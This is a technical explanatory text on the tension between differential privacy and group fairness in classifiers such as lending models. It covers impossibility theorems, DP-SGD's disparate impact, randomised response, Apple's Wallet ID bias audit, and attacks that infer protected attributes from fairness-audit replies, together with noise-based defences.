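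Later papers usually state the result in terms of equal opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns true positive rates. Suppose an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) for people's whole records and always outputs a classifier with exactly equal true positive rates. Then its classifier can be no more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. For the 1,000 customers in the earlier table, the best constant classifier approves everyone and is right about 76% of them.

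In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), Agarwal found a gap in the original proof. The proof relied on a small change to the data that was supposed to make the groups' true positive rates unequal, but both rates stayed at 100%. Agarwal proved the claim differently and extended it to approximate fairness and to most common measures of group fairness, including demographic parity.

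### The argument with four customers

Take a lender with four customers.

| Customer | Group | Savings account | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | yes | yes |
| Ben | A | no | no |
| Carl | B | yes | yes |
| Dora | B | no | no |

The rule "approve everyone with a savings account" classifies all four people correctly and satisfies equalized odds exactly. Suppose a private algorithm with ε = 1 picks this rule 90% of the time. If Ann's record is changed so that she has no savings account but would still repay, the rule rejects her, and group A's true positive rate drops to zero while group B's stays at 100%. But changing one record can lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e, so the algorithm must still pick the rule at least 33% of the time. An algorithm that never outputs an unfair classifier must give the rule probability zero on the changed data. Pure differential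 privacy then requires the rule to have probability zero on the original data too, where it classifies everyone correctly.

The general proof repeats this step. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size. Each change can shrink the probability of an output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a positive probability never reaches zero. Any classifier that the algorithm might output on one dataset is therefore a possible output on every dataset of that size, and has to be fair on all of them.

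Only constant classifiers pass this test. If a classifier treats some applicants differently from others, it must refuse some kind of applicant in one group and approve some kind in the other. Agarwal builds a dataset in which the refused group consists almost entirely of good borrowers and the approved group almost entirely of people who would default. The true positive rates are then 0% and 100%, and the gap between them exceeds any limit γ below 1.

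### Which assumption each escape drops

The proof also covers approximate fairness, so allowing a gap of γ does not remove the conflict, but it does make it much milder. For example, a classifier might satisfy equalized odds exactly on 10,000 customers in the proportions of the earlier table. Changing one record can break exact equality, and at ε = 1 the probability that training produces the same classifier is still at least 37% of what it was. Pushing a gap above 5 percentage points would take more than 40 changed records. The argument then forces only a tiny probability of an unfair output, since e^−40 is about 4 in a billion billion.

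A regulator who accepts a small chance of failure can therefore have both privacy and approximate fairness. In the same paper, Cummings and colleagues proved that a private learner can, with high probability, produce a classifier that is approximately fair and nearly as accurate as the best in its class. They also gave an efficient algorithm for a version of the problem.

Allowing a small δ together with a nonzero γ also avoids the impossibility result. Suppose the lender has bought a ready-made classifier with the error rates in the earlier table, and the regulator either certifies it or orders the lender to approve everyone. The regulator calculates how many of the 10,000 records would have to change before a gap exceeds 5 points. If a gap already exceeds 5 points, that number is zero and the regulator never certifies the classifier. If the number is one, the regulator certifies it with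 probability δ, and the probability rises with each further change as fast as the privacy definition permits. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, it reaches 96% at 16 changes and 100% at 28. This classifier would need more than 40 changes, so the regulator always certifies it, and it is right 80% of the time. The procedure is private, never certifies an unfair classifier and is more accurate than approving everyone. The probability could never rise above zero if δ were 0, and if γ were 0, a single change could break exact equality, so the regulator could certify the classifier only one time in a million.

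Protecting only the sensitive attribute helps to a limited extent. In the four-customer example, if only people's groups can change, the savings-account rule stays fair however we reassign them, because it treats everyone with the same outcome alike. But real classifiers make mistakes, and if a rule refuses some good borrowers and approves others, some assignment of groups puts all the refused ones in A, so the proof works as before. Under demographic parity, even a perfect rule fails, since all the good borrowers might be in one group. Attribute-level methods therefore also need a tolerance and either a δ or some chance of failure. Agarwal says that Jagielski and colleagues avoid the impossibility result because of δ, but their post-processing algorithm has δ = 0 and avoids it because its fairness bound can fail.

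Attribute-level protection isn't necessary either. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) protects whole records with Gaussian noise, which requires a δ. It trains a private classifier, then adjusts it for approximate demographic parity using a second set of N people, whose outcomes it doesn't need. The classifier approaches its fairness target at a rate of log(N)/√N, which matches the best non-private methods except for the logarithm. However, the adjustment uses each applicant's group at decision time, which brings legal problems.

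Papers that cite the theorem often leave out its conditions. For example, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) write in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that under differential privacy and equal opportunity "it is impossible to have non-trivially accurate classifiers", without mentioning that δ must be zero. Lowy and colleagues more carefully say that exact fairness "can be" impossible. Say and colleagues object that such results rest on unrealistic assumptions. The objection seems right about the requirement that fairness hold with certainty on every conceivable dataset, and Agarwal also suggests restricting the datasets. It is weaker against the assumption of pure differential privacy, which the ordinary Laplace mechanism satisfies.

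Pinzón and colleagues' own theorem shows that privacy is not always to blame. One of their examples, in whole numbers, has 160 loan applicants:

| Group | Savings account | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 60 | 27 |
| A | yes | 20 | 15 |
| B | no | 40 | 30 |
| B | yes | 40 | 32 |

(The groups and savings accounts are labels for the paper's abstract features.) The most accurate classifier refuses only the first row and classifies 110 people correctly, but it approves 15 of the 42 good borrowers in A and all 62 in B. Turning away good borrowers in B to equalize the approval rates would lose more accuracy than approving the first row. The best classifier with equal opportunity therefore approves everyone and classifies 104 people correctly, so exact fairness alone rules out useful accuracy in this example.

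### Private training can cost small groups more accuracy

People sometimes confuse the theorem with an experimental finding from the same year. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained neural networks with differential privacy and compared the loss of accuracy across groups, without imposing any fairness requirement.

They trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each example in a small batch, DP-SGD computes a gradient, the adjustment to the model that would most reduce the error on that example. It then clips long gradients to a fixed length, adds Gaussian noise to their sum and updates the model.

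In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from a training set with only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, it recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With privacy at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were large because the network had not yet learned the digit. Clipping cut these gradients to about the size of the noise, which then obscured them. Private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a network that classified faces by gender and was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces.

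Group size only partly explains why private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu et al., 2020) found that the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. In one of its tests, private training reduced accuracy more for men, although the ordinary model was less accurate for women. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis of small networks, attributes the unequal losses to how strong each group's distinguishing features are, how much clipping affects its gradients, and its share of the data.

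According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), private training can also widen the gap between groups on one measure but not on another. Tuning the settings for private training could remove the extra unfairness entirely, but not reliably.

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved a limit on how much privacy noise can harm fairness in simpler models such as regularised logistic regression. Noise changes a person's prediction only if it moves the decision boundary past them, so a group's error rates can't change much if the model is confident about most of its members. The noise needed for privacy moves the model by a distance of order √p/(nε), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. The difference in fairness between the private model and the non-private one therefore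 shrinks at the same rate.

At ε = 1 and 99% confidence, with sex as the sensitive attribute, this bound limits how much private training can change the fairness measures to about 10 percentage points for about 182,000 records of celebrity photographs, and about a quarter of a point for 1.5 million census records. The actual changes were smaller, but the guarantee becomes meaningful only above roughly 100,000 records, so it is of little use to a small lender. It also compares the private model only with the non-private model, which may itself be unfair, and it doesn't yet extend to neural networks like those in the 2019 experiments.

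A separate lower bound, proved in *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal et al., 2022), shows that on some data any accurate private algorithm must be less accurate for minority groups than overall. So the unequal loss of accuracy is not just a defect of DP-SGD, though Mangold and colleagues consider the data in such proofs unrealistic.

### Unequal privacy under the same ε

Groups can also differ in how much privacy they get. The parameter ε limits everyone's privacy risk, but actual risks may vary below that limit. Researchers usually measure these risks with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Learning this is different from learning the person's race, but it can also be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data has defaulted on a loan.

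Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, trained many networks on handwritten digits, with and without particular images, and set a separate attack threshold for each image. They scored the attack from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect guessing. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 points with ordinary training and 3.5 with DP-SGD. Older audits, which use one threshold for everyone or one for each group, gave gaps of at most 2.5 points with ordinary training and at most 2.6 with DP-SGD, wrongly suggesting that DP-SGD made the inequality slightly worse.

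Yang and colleagues found that groups with larger gradients were more exposed, and they reduced the disparity by giving each group its own clipping limit. In the 2019 experiment, however, the model could not learn the rare digit without its large gradients, so clipping an exposed group harder could protect its members but reduce accuracy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) similarly reports that smaller groups were more vulnerable to membership inference, and that differential privacy reduced that risk but could badly damage accuracy for them.

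Averages over a group can hide much of the risk. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a paper on chest X-ray models, describes earlier work in which the risk was concentrated in a few patients, and group size partly explained why some groups were over-represented among them. Attribute inference can be just as uneven. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, point out that an attack may guess a sensitive attribute poorly across a whole dataset but very well for a few vulnerable groups.

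In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) proposes that a group bearing more privacy risk should get proportionally more benefit. He divides each group's rate of positive predictions by its overfitting gap, which is how much more accurate the model is on the group's training records than on new ones. This gap limits how well a simple membership attack can work. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, African-Americans faced greater privacy risk and were predicted to reoffend more often, while the demographic parity gap barely changed with ε.

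On census income data, the demographic parity gap between racial groups was smallest at ε = 5 and ε = 10, but Naidu's ratios were most equal without differential privacy. This is a reason to be cautious about the ratio, because a regulator who chose the setting with the most equal ratios would give up everyone's formal privacy protection to share the risk more evenly.

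## Asking people to randomise their own answers

Most of the methods so far need someone, such as the regulator, to know everyone's true race. Local differential privacy avoids this by having customers randomise their own answers before sending them. The simplest way to do this is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 as a survey technique for questions that people tend to answer evasively.

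For a yes/no attribute, the customer (or her phone) flips a weighted coin. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, she reports her true group. Otherwise she reports the other one. A member of group A is e^ε times as likely to report A as a member of B is, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. With k groups, the probability of a true report is e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and all the false answers are equally likely. For six racial categories at ε = 1, only 35% of reports are true.

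Suppose the lender's 1,000 customers do this at ε = 1, and 300 of them belong to A. About 219 of the 300 report A truthfully, and about 188 of the 700 members of B report A falsely, so the lender receives about 408 reports of A. The lender knows the error rate, so it can correct the count. If nobody belonged to A, it would expect 269 reports of A, and each member of A raises the expected number by 0.462 (0.731 minus 0.269). The lender therefore estimates that A has (408 − 269)/0.462, or about 300, members.

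This estimate has a standard error of about 30 people. A trusted regulator that added Laplace noise to the true count at the same ε would typically be off by about 1.4. The difference grows with the number of customers, because each one adds noise. With a million customers, the local estimate is off by about 960 people, while the regulator's error stays at 1.4. Stronger privacy also increases the error. At ε = 0.1, the local estimate's standard error for 1,000 customers is about 316, which is more than the size of group A.

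The same ε also protects Ruth less well against an ordinary lender. She lives in postcode 1, where half the residents belong to A. If she reports A, the lender's estimate that she belongs to A rises from 50% to 73%, and if she reports B, it falls to 27%. When the regulator published noisy counts, 73% was the maximum, and only an attacker who knew her neighbours' groups might reach it. With randomised response, anyone who receives her report can be 73% sure of her group. In return, no file of true answers exists for anyone to steal or misuse. LinkedIn still rejected a design that would have stored randomised race labels, because it wanted no lasting link between members and such labels, even deliberately falsified ones (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*).

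### Measuring fairness with randomised groups

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) shows how to audit and train a classifier with such reports. In its setting, the lender has everyone's exact features and repayment outcomes, but only a randomised report of each person's group.

In the earlier table, the classifier approves 60% of group A and 68% of group B. At ε = 1, only 54% of the customers who report A belong to A, and 14% of those who report B also belong to A. The approval rate for each reported group is therefore a mixture of the two true rates: 63.7% for reported A and 66.9% for reported B. The true gap of 8 percentage points appears as a gap of only 3.2 points. At ε = 0.1, the apparent gap would be a third of a point.

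If the true gap is zero, both mixtures combine equal rates, so the gap between the reported groups is zero too. The converse also holds if the classifier doesn't use the reports, because randomisation multiplies the true gap by a small but nonzero number. Mozannar and colleagues proved this equivalence for any number of groups and for several definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equalized odds.

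However, the result applies to exact fairness in an unlimited population. If the limit is 5 points, an auditor who sees a gap of 3 points between reported groups at ε = 1 would pass a classifier with a true gap of more than 7. As with the simple count, the auditor can correct the figures by estimating how many members of each true group the lender approved and refused, then computing the rates from those estimates. On average this restores the 8-point gap, but the randomisation alone gives the result a standard error of about 7 points with 1,000 customers, or 0.7 with 100,000.

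The equivalence fails if the classifier uses the reports in its decisions. Suppose the lender tries to close the gap by approving about 9% of the refused customers who report A, which would bring the approval rate of both reported groups to 66.9%. Some members of B also report A and benefit from this, while 27% of A's members report B and miss out. The true approval rates would therefore be 62.6% for A and 68.8% for B, leaving about three quarters of the original gap. The lender would have to approve about 39% of the refused customers who report A to equalise the true rates, at 71.3%. The approval rate would then be 11 points higher among customers who report A than among those who report B.

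### Training a classifier on the reports

Mozannar and colleagues' learning algorithm has two steps, each using half the data. The first step treats the reported groups as true and runs the Learner-Auditor game that Jagielski and colleagues also adapted. The resulting classifier uses only ordinary features. At small ε it may still be quite unfair, because almost any classifier looks fair when the reported groups are nearly random.

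The second step adjusts the classifier's decisions as the regulator's post-processing method does, except that the approval probabilities now depend on the reported group. The linear program predicts how each choice of probabilities would affect the true groups. It uses the first classifier's error rates in each true group, which the correction supplies, and the chance that a member of each group reports A or B, which follows from ε. The final classifier needs a randomised report from every new applicant, so it has the same legal problem as other methods that use race at decision time.

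They proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, the final gap in equalized odds is at most

(8kC²/q²) × √(ln(64/β)/(2n)), where C = (e^ε + k − 2)/(e^ε − 1).

Here k is the number of groups, n is the number of customers, and q is again the share of customers in the smallest combination of group and outcome. For two groups, C is about 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. The number of customers needed for a given bound grows with the fourth power of C, so lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 1,900, compared with 10 for the trusted regulator's post-processing method.

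The formula can't be used to estimate how many customers a lender needs. With the proportions in the earlier table, it would require about 23 billion customers to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points at ε = 1 with 95% confidence. The number is this large mostly because the proof's bound is loose, not because of privacy, since the formula would still require 3.7 billion if everyone reported truthfully. For simply counting a group, going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 multiplies the number of people needed by about 110, which is probably closer to the increase an auditor would see.

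Their 2020 experiment used the Adult data, 48,842 US census records, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The two-step classifier had smaller gaps than the first step alone at every ε they tried. It was less accurate, but its accuracy improved as ε grew.

Some people may be willing to state their group openly. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2022) presents a system for this "semi-private" case. It uses the exact answers to learn how to correct the randomised ones, then trains a fair classifier on both.

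### When people don't follow the coin

All these corrections assume that a customer's chance of reporting A depends only on her true group, with no further effect from her income, postcode or repayment history. This holds if her phone flips the coin correctly and she enters her true group. But customers who don't trust the lender may enter a false one, and they may be the same people its classifier tends to refuse.

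Suppose 16 of the 120 members of A whom the lender refuses in the earlier table always answer B, whatever their coin shows. Each of them lowers the expected number of A reports by 0.73, which the correction magnifies to about 1.6 people. The auditor would then estimate that the lender refused about 95 members of A and 249 members of B, when the true figures are 120 and 224. Both groups' approval rates would come out at about 66%, and the 8-point gap would disappear from the audit. This error doesn't shrink as the number of customers grows.

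### What randomised training data does to a model

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, trained models with no fairness constraint on randomised sensitive attributes. They tested seven local methods on three data sets, randomising four columns of the training data in each and leaving the test data unchanged. On the Adult data, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 37 points to about 34 at ε = 0.25, and the model's performance fell by about 1%.

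The title of that paper overstates its results. On Texas health insurance data, randomisation widened the gap in the model's accuracy between the two groups from 17 points to 30.

The four columns, which in the Adult data were age, native country, race and sex, shared one total ε. Arcolezi and colleagues compared an equal split with one that gives more to attributes with more possible values. Under the second split, sex received less than 2% of the total, so even at a total of ε = 50, people would report their true sex only 69% of the time. The fairness measures under this split stayed slightly better than without privacy at every ε tested, probably because the model could learn little from the sex column.

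These results are compatible with the finding that private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for others. DP-SGD adds noise to everything a model learns about a rare group. Here the noise affects only a few columns, and the model can learn from the rest without added noise.

*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues, 2024) explains why randomisation often narrows gaps between groups. It assumes a model that approves an applicant if most people in the training data with the same features and group had good outcomes. Suppose that, among past customers with the same features, good borrowers outnumber defaulters by 60 in group B, while defaulters outnumber good borrowers by 20 in group A. The ordinary model approves B and refuses A. If the customers randomise their reported groups at ε = 1,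 those labelled A include 73% of the real group A and 27% of the real group B, and good borrowers among them outnumber defaulters by one or two. A model trained on these labels approves both groups. At ε = 2 the labels are more accurate, and the model still refuses A.

They proved that, among people with identical features, this kind of randomisation can shrink or remove a gap but never widen or reverse it. The gap across all applicants can still widen. For example, if the original model favours A among some applicants and B among others, the two effects may cancel out until randomisation removes one of them. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the model never favours A for some combinations of features and B for others. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experimental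 study, found that randomising several sensitive attributes reduced disparities efficiently, and that the distribution of outcomes influenced which group was more sensitive to the noise.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the way of randomising answers that most reduces the difference in outcomes between the reported groups. When there are two groups, their method has members of the larger group report either group with equal probability, while members of the smaller group report truthfully with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, or 82% at ε = 1. In the earlier table, 67% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, a difference of 13 points. Ordinary randomised response reduces this difference to 5.4 points, and the new method reduces it to 3.7.

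The new method is worse for an auditor, though, because it shrinks the difference by making the reports less informative. The standard error of the count of group A rises from 30 people to 47.

On data about law students, the new method nearly halved the gaps between men and women in the model's predictions as ε increased, with similar accuracy. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also used it in place of randomised response in Mozannar and colleagues' two-step algorithm. On the law-school data, it gave smaller gaps than randomised response at most values of ε. On the Adult data, it gave smaller gaps only at larger values of ε, and was more accurate but less fair at smaller ones. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, a demographic parity gap of 24 points between racial groups remained at ε = 1. A leading fairness method without privacy left a gap of 27 points at the same accuracy, and a regulator would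 probably not consider either result fair.

### What the other columns reveal

Randomising the race column hides little about a person whose other columns predict her race. Suppose a customer's surname and postcode make it 95% likely that she belongs to A. If she reports B at ε = 1, the lender's estimate falls only to 87%.

The lender can also learn from the reports which features to use. In the two-postcode example, it could estimate the number of group A members in each postcode with a standard error of about 21, which is precise enough to show that postcode is a good proxy. A larger lender could train a model to predict the reports from all its customers' features, which would find the best proxies for race without any true labels.

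Arcolezi and colleagues randomised several columns partly for this reason. But when columns share a total ε, each one becomes noisier. If four yes/no attributes share ε = 1 equally, people would report each one truthfully only 56% of the time. A lender also needs exact incomes and repayment records, and these may be proxies too.

### Apple's check of digital identity cards

In 2022, Apple released IDs in Wallet, which lets people in some US states store a driving licence or identity card on their iPhone. The applicant photographs the card and takes a selfie, and the state decides whether to approve the application. The process might fail more often for some groups, such as people with darker skin or older people. Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, dated December 2025, describes how the company monitors for such bias. If applicants agree, Apple collects their age, sex, apparent skin tone and,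 if available, race or ethnicity, together with the state's decision.

According to an Apple support page, the phone applies differential privacy to this information before the information leaves the device. Apple collects it for 90 days after someone adds an ID, and they can withdraw at any time.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, held two workshops with 38 experts about Apple's method. The white paper that followed, *Eyes Off My Data* by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, calls the method differentially private federated statistics. In federated statistics, an analyst sends a question to many phones, each phone computes its own answer, and the analyst receives only a combined report. The white paper recommends adding noise on each phone and also using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server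 only the total. Unlike the lender, a server that sees only totals can't use Ruth's own report to update its guess about her.

Apple is a founding partner of the Partnership and helps fund it, and an Apple employee sat on its board when the white paper came out. The Partnership paid for the study itself and did not assess how well Apple's check worked. Neither Apple's privacy notice nor its support page gives the value of ε or any results, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is or whether Apple found any bias. Villeneuve and colleagues stress that how private a system is depends on the choice of ε, and that a company with a high ε may overstate the privacy it provides.

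The white paper also warns that a small ε can make small groups undetectable. Take, for example, a religious sect with 20 members among 500 people. If everyone used randomised response at ε = 1, the estimate of the sect's size would have a standard error of about 21, so an analyst could not distinguish it from zero, let alone check how the system treats its members. At ε = 4 the standard error would be about 3, but a member's randomised answer could then shift the odds that they belong to the sect by a factor of 55. The white paper recommends setting ε with the people most at risk of harm in mind, and suggests that small groups might sometimes prefer a larger value so that an audit can include them.

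The time limit involves a similar choice. A short collection period limits how often a company can question the same phone, but fewer members of a small group will be taking part at any one time. Repeated questions can reveal the true answer. If a phone randomised its answer afresh each time at ε = 1, and an analyst could link 25 of its answers to the same question, the majority answer would be right about 99% of the time. Villeneuve and colleagues therefore suggest setting one privacy limit for all the questions in a given period, rather than one for each question.

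Other problems would exist even without the noise. Skin tone is an imperfect stand-in for race, and a form that offers only "male" and "female" misrepresents people who are neither. Taking part is also voluntary, and people who fear being targeted because of their identity may be less willing to share it. According to an analysis by Mozannar and colleagues, an audit can rely on volunteers to compare acceptance rates only if people in the same group are equally likely to share their data whether or not the state accepts them. Apple shows its request at the end of the setup process, so anyone who gives up before then, perhaps because the camera doesn't recognise their face, is missing from the comparison.

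Differential privacy covers only the reports that Apple collects for this check. To verify a state ID, Apple also temporarily receives the applicant's name, address, date of birth and selfie, from which someone could often guess her sex or race. She has to rely on Apple's promise to delete that information.

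## Recovering people's groups from reports about a model's fairness

In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) describe how financial institutions often keep race data from the people who build their models. The developers see customers' ordinary features and repayment records, while a compliance team holds the race data. Developers submit a model to the compliance team, which replies with a fairness measure such as the demographic parity gap on a test set of customers. The developers then decide whether to keep the model. These replies can reveal customers' race even though the team never shares the race data itself.

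Suppose the test set has 1,000 customers, 900 in group B and 100 in group A, and the team reports B's approval rate minus A's. The developers submit a model that refuses Ruth, then a second model that differs only in approving her. If Ruth is in B, B's approval rate rises by 1/900, so the gap grows by about 0.11 percentage points. If she is in A, A's rate rises by 1/100, so the gap shrinks by 1 percentage point. The two reports therefore reveal her group, even though the models are almost equally accurate and neither looks suspicious.

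Rounding the replies to whole percentage points wouldn't hide Ruth's group. The rounded gap always drops by 1 point if she is in A, whereas if she is in B it stays the same or, about one time in nine, rises by 1 point.

Reporting only the size of the gap, without its sign, doesn't help much either. If a model approves only Ruth, a gap of 1/900 means she is in the larger group, and a gap of 1/100 means she is in the smaller one. If the groups are equally large, the developers can approve Ruth together with one other customer. The gap is zero exactly when the two belong to different groups. Repeating this with other customers sorts them all into two unlabelled groups, and the developers can label both if they already know one person's race. Hamman and colleagues extend the attack to other fairness measures, though a question about true positive rates exposes only people who would repay. The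 attack also works when the replies come from an outside auditor, as in regulators' audits of Meta, if the auditor gives exact figures for people the company can identify.

### Solving for everyone at once

The developers can recover all 1,000 groups by treating the replies as equations. Each approved member of B adds 1/900 to the gap, and each approved member of A subtracts 1/100. If vⱼ stands for customer j's unknown contribution, and hᵢⱼ is 1 if model i approves that customer and 0 if not, then

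gapᵢ = hᵢ₁v₁ + hᵢ₂v₂ + … + hᵢₙvₙ.

If a thousand models make linearly independent decisions, they give a thousand equations for a thousand unknowns, and no equation follows from the others. Ordinary models are enough, since the developers can train one good model and make a thousand copies, each with one customer's decision reversed.

The developers need far fewer questions if one group is small. In the example, a model that approves K customers would have a gap of K/900 if all of them were in B. Each approved member of A lowers the gap by 1/900 + 1/100, or 1/90. So the developers can subtract the real gap from K/900 and multiply by 90 to get the exact number of A's members among the approved customers. If A had only one member, they could find that person in ten questions by approving half of the remaining candidates each time.

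With more members, the developers need a technique called compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few totals if most of the numbers are zero. The list has a zero for every member of B and 1/90 for every member of A. The developers submit models with partly random outputs, then use linear programming to find, among the lists that fit all the replies, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With high probability this is the true list. The number of questions grows in proportion to N₀ ln(n/N₀), where n is the number of customers and N₀ is the size of the smaller group. Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 230 questions for a group of 100 among 1,000 customers, and 46 for a group of 10.

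Hamman and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data. The sensitive attribute was race (Black or White), and about 10% of the people were Black. They trained one model to predict income and made the others by adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each of its scores. The altered models averaged about 86% accuracy, close to the original. In a test set of 100 people, 40 exact replies revealed everyone's race, and in a test set of 1,000, 400 replies were enough. On German credit data, where 310 of the 1,000 applicants were women, recovering everyone's sex took 800 replies.

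The attack requires the developers to know who is in the test set and what each model decides about those people. A compliance team could therefore test the models on customers whom the developers can't identify. Hamman and colleagues warn that such a test set may not represent the customers the model was built for.

### Noise that fits the size of the groups

The compliance team can also add noise to its replies so that they satisfy attribute-level differential privacy. The Laplace mechanism scales the noise to the gap's sensitivity, which is the most that moving one person to the other group could change the gap in any data set of the same size. The worst case is a group with two members, of whom the model approves one. If the refused member moves to the other group, the first group's approval rate rises from 50% to 100%, so the sensitivity is just over one half. In the actual data, the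 smaller group has 100 people, and one person can change the gap by at most 1.11 percentage points. The Laplace mechanism adds about 45 times as much noise as it would if it scaled the noise to that maximum.

The team can't scale the noise to the 1.11 points, because that number depends on the group sizes, which are private. The noise would be larger for a group of two than for a group of three, so a very large error would be much more likely with two members. The ratio of the two probabilities has no upper limit, which differential privacy forbids.

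Smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007, avoids this problem. For every possible data set, one works out how far a single change could move the answer, and multiplies this by e^(−βk), where k is the number of people whose group would have to change to get there from the real data. The smooth sensitivity is the largest result. Because it changes by at most a factor of e^β when one person's group changes, the size of the noise reveals little. Hamman and colleagues set β to ε/(6m), where m is the number of replies that share ε. For m replies, the smooth sensitivity is the larger of

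m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀ and e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/(6m)) × (m/(n − 1) + m/2),

where N₁ is the size of the larger group.

For one reply at ε = 1, the team would have to change 98 people's groups to reach the worst case, so the formula divides the worst case's effect by about 12 million. The smooth sensitivity is then the 1.11 points. To keep δ at zero, Hamman and colleagues multiply it by 6/ε and by a random number from the Cauchy distribution. This distribution has a central peak like the Laplace distribution but produces extreme values far more often. Half of all replies are off by more than 6.7 points, compared with 35 under the ordinary Laplace mechanism, but one in twenty is off by more than 85. They also offer a version with Laplace noise and a small δ.

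The advantage of smooth sensitivity shrinks as the developers ask more questions. If ten replies share ε = 1, the discount for each changed person becomes so small that the worst case matters again. The noise scale is then about 590 points for smooth sensitivity and 500 for the ordinary mechanism, which is too much for either reply to be useful.

In the Adult experiment, adding noise to the replies protected most people's race. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the recovered groups and the average error of the replies. In each pair, the first figure is for smooth sensitivity and the second is for ordinary Laplace noise. Each ε covers all the replies together.

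| Test set | ε | Groups recovered | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 replies | no noise | 100% | 0 |
| | 100 | 67% / 47% | 0.07 / 2.8 |
| | 10 | 49% / 43% | 1.2 / 24 |
| | 5 | 55% / 57% | 7.8 / 66 |
| 1,000 people, 400 replies | no noise | 100% | 0 |
| | 100 | 55% / 49% | 0.02 / 5.4 |
| | 10 | 52% / 52% | 4.2 / 22 |
| | 5 | 52% / 49% | 14 / 89 |

These errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's own theorems. For 40 replies about 100 people at ε = 100, the formula for smooth sensitivity gives a typical error of about 27 points, not the reported 0.07. At ε = 5, both methods should need noise larger than any possible gap, and smooth sensitivity should need more than the other method. The low recovery rates are still believable, since extra noise would only make recovery harder. But a compliance team shouldn't expect replies this accurate at these values of ε,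 which are large, since even ε = 5 lets one person's entry shift the odds by a factor of 148.

### Publishing noisy counts

The team can give the developers a much more accurate result by adding noise to counts and letting them compute the gap. For each model, it publishes noisy counts of the approved customers and the refused customers who belong to A. The developers know the totals, so they can work out B's numbers by subtraction. As with the postcode counts earlier, each count needs Laplace noise of scale 1 at ε = 1. Suppose the model approves 60 of the 100 members of A and 612 of the 900 members of B. The computed gap is within 5 percentage points of the truth 99.9% of the time. If the team instead adds noise to the gap itself, the result is that close 41% of the time with noise scaled to smooth sensitivity, and less than 10% of the time with the ordinary Laplace mechanism.

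In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested noisy counts in simulated audits of two models for racial bias. One model predicted which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. With samples of more than 5,000 people, auditors could rely on the results at ε = 0.05. With 1,000 people, they needed an ε of about 0.5, and the estimates were still rough. In one test at that setting, only 41% of the estimates fell within the range that the full data gave, although the estimates were very unlikely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

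Their ε is defined for adding or removing one person's record. If the table shows both groups, changing a person's group alters two counts, so the same noise gives a weaker guarantee, with twice the stated ε.

Counts alone can support a serious finding. Zaccour and colleagues mention that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts in its 2021 investigation of the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. They advise against replacing real records with synthetic ones. Data from PrivBayes, a generator that can satisfy differential privacy, made the groups appear to fare equally even when they did not.

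Even with noisy counts, each answer adds to the privacy loss. If ten models share ε = 1 equally, each gets ε = 0.1, and with 1,000 customers the standard deviation of the error in the gap rises from about 1.1 points to 11. A team that size can therefore answer only a few questions before it has to stop, accept a larger total ε or give answers too noisy to use. With 100,000 customers in the same proportions, it could answer a hundred questions at a total of ε = 1, each with an error of about 1.1 points.

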